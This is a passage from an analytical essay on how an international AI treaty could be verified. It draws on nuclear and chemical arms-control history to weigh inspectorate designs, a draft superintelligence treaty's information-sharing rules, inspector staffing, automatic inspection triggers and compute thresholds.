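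These figures show which arrangements governments chose but don't measure how well they worked. A challenge inspection that no state has ever requested counts the same as one that takes place every month. The count also leaves out treaties that governments never signed because they could not agree on inspectors. The percentages appear to be shares of mechanisms rather than treaties, since no whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer comes to 4.9%. A treaty with many kinds of inspection would therefore count several times.

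*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, uses the same database to score the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. It gives the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and less to the independence of the inspectors. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START, the INF Treaty and the 2015 Iran deal. The biological weapons convention scored 18.82. The paper finds that treaties among many states had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous. It attributes the strong verification in the American–Soviet treaties to politics, because each side had the same reason and ability to demand strict checks from the other.

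The Iran deal had a high score, 48.82, but the United States left it after three years, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. The scores also rise with deep access, with nothing subtracted for the secrets it exposes. Case studies can fill some of these gaps. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines instances of non-compliance under each agreement as well as its powers and governance.

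### An inspector who reports only the verdict

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could remove the transparency–security trade-off. A state would open its sites to an independent inspectorate, which would tell other governments only whether the state was complying.

Their model shows why this would help. In the invented example used earlier, state A had to detect about 18% of state B's failed attempts to arm. In the steep case, using its own inspectors to do this raised A's conflict value from 4 to 6.9, above the safe limit of 6.72. If an inspectorate released only its verdict, A's conflict value would stay at 4 however closely the inspectors looked, and a deal would be possible.

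This works only if both sides trust the inspectorate. A may fear that the inspectors are biased and won't report cheating. Suppose they would find 25% of failed attempts, including the 10% that A's satellites detect anyway. If they reported only half of the remaining 15%, A would learn of 17.5%, slightly too few to deter B. B may fear that A's spies will infiltrate the inspectorate, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM. If A could see everything the inspectors saw, A's conflict value would be 6.9 again and B would keep the inspectors out.

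A verdict may also fail to persuade governments that have not seen the evidence. The IAEA's Board supported a special inspection in North Korea after its members saw satellite pictures of the two sites. They might have hesitated if Hans Blix had told them only that North Korea was not complying.

### A new body or an "IAEA for AI"?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation and advise against giving the job to the IAEA. They would copy the OPCW's way of working with industry and the test-ban treaty's reliance on a permanent monitoring network. The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any technical data companies volunteered. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important data centres and go elsewhere when the network detected something unusual or a member asked them to.

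One argument for a new body is that it could adapt faster. The chemical treaty's inspection rules have changed little since 1997, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI's abilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their methods continually. The IAEA and its partners needed just over two years, from November 1980 to February 1983, to agree on a standard approach to centrifuge plants. But a new body would not automatically be faster, since governments would still have to approve the rules.

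Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually copy the agency's structure rather than use the agency itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would monitor how governments regulate their own companies and, like the IAEA, share the technology's benefits. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes and would try inspecting data centres only after it had developed safeguards and begun to monitor compliance. Countries that did not meet its standards could not import the most advanced chips.

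This gradual approach lets officials gain experience before they ask for access to anything secret. But the network Belfield describes consisted of the United States and its allies and partners, with no Chinese member. If the agency took most of its first staff and methods from that network, China could reasonably worry about bias and spying.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests a more drastic arrangement, an international monopoly on AI, which it argues would need less invasive monitoring but could erode national sovereignty. If every large training run outside the monopoly were forbidden, inspectors would not have to judge whether a private run was within the limits, but the monopoly would hold the secrets that every government wanted.

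### A draft treaty with two main readers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed rules. The draft agreement would ban most training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A technical body would coordinate monitoring under the control of an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

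The draft protects secrets in many ways. Before a monitored run, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data, but the body's staff would view them under supervision and the developer would log their access. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and could not remove any data. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic checks.

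Article X then requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates. It may not "filter or withhold" anything from them. This rule conflicts with several of the protections, as the table shows.

| Information | Protection in the draft | What the unfiltered rule would do |
|---|---|---|
| A whistleblower's name | The technical body reveals it only when strictly necessary | Send it to Washington and Beijing, even if the whistleblower works for one of them |
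| A trained model handed over for testing | Governments get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees | Send it to both, if a model counts as information |
| A government's tip about a secret site | The technical body takes precautions to protect state secrets | Send it to the accused government, if that is the United States or China |
| Unrelated secrets seen in a challenge inspection | Inspectors pass on only what concerns the agreement | Send both governments anything that reaches the technical body's files |

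Scher and colleagues think each power will insist on judging compliance from its own analysis, and that two independent efforts would provide a backup if the technical body missed something. They think the technical body would not need its own intelligence service, because governments would already have strong reasons to watch for violations. They accept that inspections may leak sensitive information, but consider an unrestrained race to superintelligence more dangerous.

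Their argument about independent judgement is realistic. In 1991 some of UNSCOM's American team leaders reported directly to Washington until Rolf Ekeus found out and stopped them. Under the draft, such reporting would be legal and China would receive the same information. The INF Treaty gives some support to an exchange on equal terms, since American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's factories for 13 years while reporting to their own governments. But they stood at the gates and measured missiles, whereas the draft's inspectors would read training code.

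Sharing inspection reports openly would not necessarily stop governments from secretly collecting intelligence either. The antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's camera relays intercepted ordinary military messages, which the inspectors did not want. A government that had received every inspection report would still have had a reason to install the antennas.

Other countries would be in a weaker position than the two powers. Each would have to give the technical body a register of all its clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, including their locations and connections, and update the register every 90 days. After five years, Washington and Beijing would each have about 20 versions, enough to see where a country was expanding and how fast, while that country would have no right to the same information about them.

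The draft also allows military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips in declared places, because they would be easier to disable, but a host state would see that as a danger. Iran has made a similar complaint about the results of IAEA inspections.

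The two powers could judge for themselves without receiving copies of everything. Each could examine the equipment, choose which records the sealed cluster tests, and watch the checks. The technical body would then send out the results and keep the code at the site. This would address much of the authors' first concern, but it depends on unfinished technology.

### Finding inspectors, and keeping them

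Inspectors on loan from governments or companies bring current knowledge, and the inspectorate does not have to match their salaries. But because they expect to return to their employers, they have more reason than permanent staff to serve interests other than the inspectorate's. The United Nations preferred permanent staff after UNSCOM for this reason.

AI experts are unusually hard to hire as permanent staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on the most advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. At the top of both ranges, one engineer costs as much as 23 inspectors. Governments could afford a few, since even 100 experts at $3 million each would cost $300 million a year, about a tenth of what 100,000 H100 chips cost in 2025. It may be harder to persuade an international body to pay some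 of its staff so much more than others.

The inspectorate could need fewer experts than this suggests. Ordinary technicians can count chips, check seals and trace cables, and they would learn little about the models. A small group of specialists could design the tests and investigate unclear results. They would see the most valuable secrets, so the inspectorate would need to choose and supervise them with particular care.

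Most candidates would have ties to the companies they inspected or to competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. All the companies whose staff they counted are American or Chinese. Inspectors may also return to industry. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years, and according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues it already loses experienced people as a result. In AI, a former inspector could take one company's training methods to another. A two-year ban on working for a rival would reduce this risk but make the job less attractive.

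Hosts will want a right to refuse individual inspectors, as they have with the IAEA. The draft agreement goes further for challenge inspections by requiring both the accused state and the state that requested the visit to approve the team. With so few experts, refusals could do more damage than they do in the nuclear field. If an inspectorate had 30 specialists and ten were American and ten Chinese, mutual refusals would leave it with ten to visit either country. A treaty could let each state refuse a fixed number of inspectors without giving a reason and require it to justify any further refusals.

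### Tips, files and reports

After UNSCOM, Blix wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors. The draft's unfiltered rule would reverse this. If Japan told the technical body about a hidden data centre in China, Beijing would receive the tip and might work out where it came from, so Japan would probably keep its best information to itself. Scher and colleagues mention a possible remedy, the "third party rule" among intelligence services, which forbids passing on shared information without the permission of the service that supplied it. The draft would need an exception to its unfiltered rule to allow this. The inspectorate would also have to give the accused state enough detail to answer, which the IAEA could not always do for Iran.

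A treaty should also specify how long the inspectorate may keep what it collects. The draft's articles on information set no date for deleting it. Old files are useful when a new suspicion arises, but a spy who gets into the archive can take years of them at once. As a compromise, the inspectorate could keep the hashes from the network gateway described earlier and leave the original records with the host. It could then check an old record without having stored the contents, provided the host had not destroyed that record.

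Routine reports to all members could cover only whether each state had complied and whether any questions were still open. Removing company names from more detailed figures would not hide much. Belfield expects rules for the most advanced AI to concern only five to ten companies, so a reader who saw that one unnamed laboratory had doubled its computing could probably guess which it was. If a question remained open, the inspectorate could show the relevant evidence to a small group of governments, as the IAEA did with the pictures of North Korea. The treaty would have to define when this could happen, or members could keep raising questions to see more evidence.

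### Should a visit need an accuser?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. They argue that states do not request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. Syria, which Russia supported, fits this explanation. But no member of the chemical weapons treaty has ever requested a challenge inspection of anyone, so protectors cannot be the only reason. An automatic trigger would also help when states hold back for other reasons, since no government would have to accuse another publicly or risk looking foolish.

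It would also send inspectors to many honest hosts. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 data centres and wrongly flags 1% of them each month. Inspectors would make 120 unnecessary visits a year, and each would expose something. If half of the data centres were in one country, that country would receive 60 of these visits, three times the 20 challenge inspections a year that the draft agreement allows. The monthly false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.33% to stay within that limit. A less sensitive trigger would achieve this but miss more violations, and a cheat who learned the setting could stay just below it.

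The draft agreement does not require an accuser either, because the technical body's own analysis can lead to a challenge inspection. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any inspection of their own sites. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A council of two could similarly let every properly triggered inspection proceed unless both members objected. The country being inspected could still refuse entry, but only by openly breaching the treaty.

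## How far does the nuclear record carry over to AI?

When the IAEA began its inspections, governments would have regarded short-notice visits as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty", according to an agency history that Baker quotes. They later accepted such visits as an important part of safeguards. In his 2023 study, Baker argues that attitudes to inspecting AI could change in the same way.

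### The hopeful case

Baker takes the objections that governments raised to nuclear inspections and asks whether an AI treaty would face worse ones. The location of a data centre may be sensitive, but nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their missiles. Owners of AI chips may dislike having inspectors near their secrets, but governments accepted inspectors beside centrifuges and covered warheads. The agency reported in 1998 that nobody had substantiated a single leak of safeguards information since 1970, and that no inspected government had complained of one. (Iran's accusations came later.)

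In each of the three groups of nuclear agreements, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure. This is limited evidence that the systems work, because few states are known to have tested them by cheating. Under the American and Soviet treaties with inspections, the only known accusation of serious secret cheating is one the United States made against Russia 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, long after the treaty's inspections had ended. The IAEA's findings are also incomplete. For 2021, it had not finished judging whether 60 of the 132 states with both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

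The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA safeguards first covered only research reactors, then all declared plants, and after the discoveries in Iraq they began to cover undeclared ones too. Washington and Moscow inspected medium-range missiles before the long-range missiles that mattered more to them. An AI inspectorate could therefore start with limited powers, as long as governments could easily extend them.

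Baker sets two conditions for his optimism. Engineers must develop affordable ways to check AI chips without exposing secrets, and governments must set up a first, incomplete inspection system that they can strengthen when the political will arises.

The first condition is partly met, since engineers have designed such methods and tested some components. In 2025 Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but many of the answers still needed research. Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. For example, chips that securely count their own operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. If work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

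Governments have done much less about the second condition. The European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the United States required reports on large training runs under a 2023 order, which it revoked in January 2025. Ansari found that such rules relied on the developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. No international body inspects data centres.

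Baker's argument also has a gap. Baker calls a difficulty manageable if at least one nuclear inspection system overcame one as hard, but different systems overcame different difficulties. The superpowers revealed their missile bases to each other but kept inspectors outside their missile factories. IAEA inspectors go inside enrichment plants, but mostly in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty might need the two leading rivals to let inspectors examine how they make their most valuable products, which no nuclear agreement required. A small trial would show whether this matters. If the United States and China each let the other count the chips in one commercial data centre, and both wanted to continue after a year, Baker's case would be much stronger. If they refused even that, better technology would probably not be enough.

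### The doubtful case

Daley thinks the familiar problems of verification make each other worse in AI. Suppose a company with 100,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips reports every week how much computing each project used. A rival's analysts use the reports to work out when the company starts its big experiments, so the company's government insists on reporting only a yearly total. That protects the company's schedule, but it could also hide a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take 24% of a week's computing on those chips but only 0.5% of a year's.

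Opponents of the treaty in the rival country can now correctly point out that the reports prove very little. They demand inspectors inside the building, which makes the company's government more afraid of spying, so it offers less. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because it reveals more secrets as well as more violations from the same data. Daley concludes that a better monitoring system can make an agreement harder to reach.

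His main remedy is filterability. Before a treaty takes effect, its technical body would specify what each monitoring channel could reveal besides compliance, and to what kind of adversary. After testing the channels for leaks, the body would limit how long anyone kept the data. It would also give the host auditable evidence of what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on, so that the host would not have to trust them to forget what they saw.

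Daley concedes that some leakage is unavoidable and that filterability can slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it. He acknowledges that it applies only to the channels in the treaty, so it cannot restrict what intelligence agencies learn from their own satellites and spies. He also accepts that it cannot determine how much remaining doubt a government should accept. He says it is conjecture that filterability would work against a hostile state at all.

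In some nuclear cases, leaders changed their minds about the danger of openness, or the two sides learned something together, before either had solved the problem of leaks. Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that Soviet leaders once feared openness partly because it might make their own citizens doubt the system. In the mid-1980s they decided they needed less secrecy, which helped make intrusive inspections possible. Joint experiments also changed what both superpowers thought their instruments could show about nuclear tests.

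Researchers could measure the leaks directly. They could give two teams of analysts the same public information about an AI company, give one team a year of the company's compliance reports as well, and ask both to predict its next large training run. The difference in accuracy would measure the leak Daley fears. If there were no difference, the reports would be safe in at least that respect.

### Better monitoring or better spying?

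In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) examines how new technology affects the trade-off between transparency and security. She asks whether a tool lets a state monitor from outside without permission, whether the host can confirm what the tool collects, and whether the tool helps anyone hide things.

Small satellites do well on this test because they photograph the host whether or not a treaty exists, so using the pictures to check compliance creates no new danger. They can also make visits less risky, since a host gives little away by admitting inspectors to a base that anyone can see in commercial images. Drones that fly over a country with its consent do worse because they can change course to look at something else, and the state that owns them would have to reveal how they work to prove that they had not.

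Vaynman expected AI to make agreements less likely overall. A host can set a camera's direction and sharpness, but if AI analyses the pictures, the host no longer knows which details are harmless. The inspecting state could reassure the host only by revealing its algorithms, which are also secret. She also doubted that AI was reliable enough for monitoring, since small changes to an image could make a program mistake a sloth for a racing car. AI has improved greatly since 2021, so reliability is less of an objection, but there is more reason to worry about what analysts could infer from the pictures.

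Satellites replaced visits in 1972, but the prospects of remote sensing doing the same for AI are mixed. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods, and Scher and Thiergart would use visits in place of technology that is still immature. Ansari reports that software using records from cooperating cloud companies can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy, but that nobody has systematically tested it on deliberately disguised work. The software also needs data from inside the building.

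A blind trial could narrow the disagreement. Analysts would watch 50 data centres from outside for several months and say which were training large models, while some operators tried to mislead them. If the analysts were usually right, a treaty would need fewer visits. Otherwise, inspectors would depend on the host's cooperation and on the kind of tools that Vaynman thought would frighten the host.

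### Uranium, chips and copies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers widely agreed that AI differs from nuclear technology in several ways, including its intangible software, its speed of change and the large role of private companies. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because people can also learn from nuclear methods that would fail for AI.

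Nuclear inspectors can sometimes find evidence even when they arrive late. Environmental sampling, for example, found traces of enriched uranium at Iran's Kalaye workshop despite six months of delay. AI chips are not radioactive, and a company that trained a secret model and then erased the records would leave no physical residue to sample. AI inspectors therefore need equipment that records evidence during training. Even a successful inspection cannot recover a copy of the model that has already left the building.

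In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect a dangerous system in advance. This is a strong objection to a treaty on what models can do, but a weaker one to a limit on computing, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use.

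One advantage chips have over uranium is that very few companies can make the most advanced ones. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated this production, with Samsung and Intel as its only rivals. Ansari estimates that this concentration could weaken enough by about 2032 to make new chip features hard to impose, or by about 2036 on a more optimistic view. If the earlier date is right, chips that count their own operations would come too late. Inspectors could gauge how urgent this is by choosing one year's output from a single factory and trying to find every chip two years later.

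### When permitted and banned work look the same

Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring the uranium, but they have no similar test for chips. According to Ansari, adapting a finished model to a new task usually takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. For a model trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, about as many as the largest in 2026, that is less than 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer could declare the original run and later adapt the model for cyberattacks while staying well below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

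Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their "dead zone", but governments can sometimes make permitted and restricted items distinguishable even when the technology itself does not, as the INF negotiators did for missiles in canisters. Hatz cites a proposal to draw on that treaty to make permitted AI systems easier to tell from restricted ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest slow links between groups of chips. These might make data centres that serve customers easier to tell from those that train models, unless developers learned to train the best models over slow connections.

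### Can a treaty keep up?

The non-proliferation system took about 25 years to negotiate and put in place, according to McNamara (2024) in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*. Belfield notes that governments took thirteen years after founding the IAEA to agree on its model inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153. According to Ansari, the computation used to train the leading AI models grew 350 million times over a recent thirteen-year period, roughly doubling every six months. If that rate continued, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run would be a sixty-fourth of the largest run in three years.

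A cap on computing would slow this growth, but developers would keep learning to do more with less, so the treaty would need rules that officials could change quickly. Baker found that the IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Changes that needed the approval of national parliaments took years longer and still do not apply everywhere. A treaty could put its threshold in an annex that members could amend by vote, although a government that feared losing such a vote might not sign.

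European Union law allows officials to update its threshold of 10²⁵ operations but has no automatic formula for doing so, and researchers have recommended raising it to 10²⁶. The time the EU takes to make this change will give some idea of how fast a larger group of less friendly governments could act.

### What if a small lead is decisive?

The superpowers limited their missiles when each could already destroy the other, so neither gave up a chance of winning. Daley warns that rivals in AI may have no such balance if a small lead can become a permanent monopoly.

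His condition for an agreement is that the leader would lose more from an emergency race than it would gain from secrecy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the leader would lose 10 units from such a race and gain 200 from a monopoly. If secrecy raised its chance of a monopoly by two percentage points, secrecy would be worth only 4 units, and the leader should accept monitoring. If secrecy raised the chance by ten points, it would be worth 20, and the leader should refuse. A modest change in expectations could therefore end a government's interest in a treaty.

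After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it because it thought the plan would make American dominance permanent. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. She also describes a proposal to create a similar balance for AI, in which each power could sabotage the other's data centres if it tried to gain a monopoly. Inspections that helped a rival work out which transformers to sabotage would then be part of the deterrent, but that would hardly make states more willing to accept them.

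Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, also stress political conditions. They found that nearly 40% of the 128 arms control treaties they examined had no oversight, and that states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s but none in the following decade. They attribute the successes to mutual trust at a time of great mutual vulnerability. Egel and Vaynman disagree about trust, pointing out that the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty during a tense period. In their view, each side needs to believe that the other expects to benefit, not that it is honest.

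The most useful evidence would be how long competitors take to catch up. Ansari cites research showing that Chinese models became competitive within months of leading American releases. As long as that remains true, a lead looks temporary. If the gap widened with each new generation, perhaps because the best models were speeding up their developers' research, the leader would have less and less reason to sign a treaty.

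### Who would have to open up?

The NPT puts most of the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises this system because the inspected states have little control over how it is enforced and the most worrying states can decline the Additional Protocol.

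An AI treaty would have to start with the strongest powers, the United States and China, and the American national security exclusion suggests how strongly Washington might resist inspection. Missile treaties are a better precedent than the IAEA because the two strongest powers inspected each other. In return, each got the other to reduce its missiles or stop adding to them.

It is less clear what the leading AI powers would receive. They already have the technology, so they would not need the NPT's reward. Under Daley's agreement, each would gain only a warning of what the other was doing. Cold War history suggests this may not be enough. According to a study from SIPRI, the Swedish peace research institute, the United States considered promises to disarm worthless without controls, while the Soviet Union considered monitoring without disarmament "tantamount to espionage". China might take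 the same view of an AI treaty that required monitoring but no restraint. A draft that paired inspections with a real limit on training would test whether China objected to the inspections themselves or to getting nothing in exchange.

### How much verification is enough?

No inspection system can detect every violation, so someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) argues that this decision is itself political. In her history of the test-ban talks, governments agreed on verification when the most important people at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought the checks would not cost too much. Opponents used the real difficulties of verification to prevent a treaty. Her study runs up to the Reagan administration's announcement that a full test ban was not a priority even if it could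 be verified satisfactorily.

Daley takes an example from her work. A bomb that explodes in a large underground cavity shakes the ground less, so a state might be able to disguise a test this way. The effect is real, but using it would require suitable rock, a huge excavation and a way to hide both the digging and any escaping gas. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheating state would manage all this, and supporters assumed that it would not. Neither side's conclusion followed from the physics alone. The 1963 dispute over whether to have three or seven inspections a year was of the same kind.

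In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) make a sharper accusation about the 1982 to 1990 talks on two smaller test agreements. They argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and then presented it as a fatal flaw, when the real obstacle was that successive administrations wanted to keep testing new weapons. Their account takes a side, and some officials may have sincerely feared cheating, but it is hard to explain the Reagan announcement by the limits of seismic monitoring.

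A more practical standard is whether a violation would matter before the other side could respond. The New Atlantis' *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?* (2010) suggests that the United States might not be in serious danger if Russia deployed 1,566 warheads, about 1% more than New START allowed. How much a violation matters also depends on the size of the country's arsenal. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, which discusses a proposed ban on making material for nuclear weapons, observes that 30 extra bombs would not transform the position of a country with 200 or 300, but doubt about even one or two matters a great deal in a country that is supposed to have none.

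With AI too, the same inspections could be good enough for one agreement and useless for another. Suppose inspectors miss a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations. The run would probably give the cheating country little advantage under Daley's agreement, which lets both countries train models more than ten times that size if they declare them. Under the draft treaty that bans training above 10²⁴ operations, it would be a hundred times the limit.

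Governments could make it harder to disguise a political objection as a technical one by writing down their standard before anyone tests the equipment. They might require, for example, a 95% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁶ operations within 60 days. Daley wants both sides to agree beforehand on the assumptions about cheating used in such tests, and independent teams to repeat the results. If the equipment failed, the critics would have been right about the technology, but if it passed and they asked for 99%, they would have to explain what had changed.
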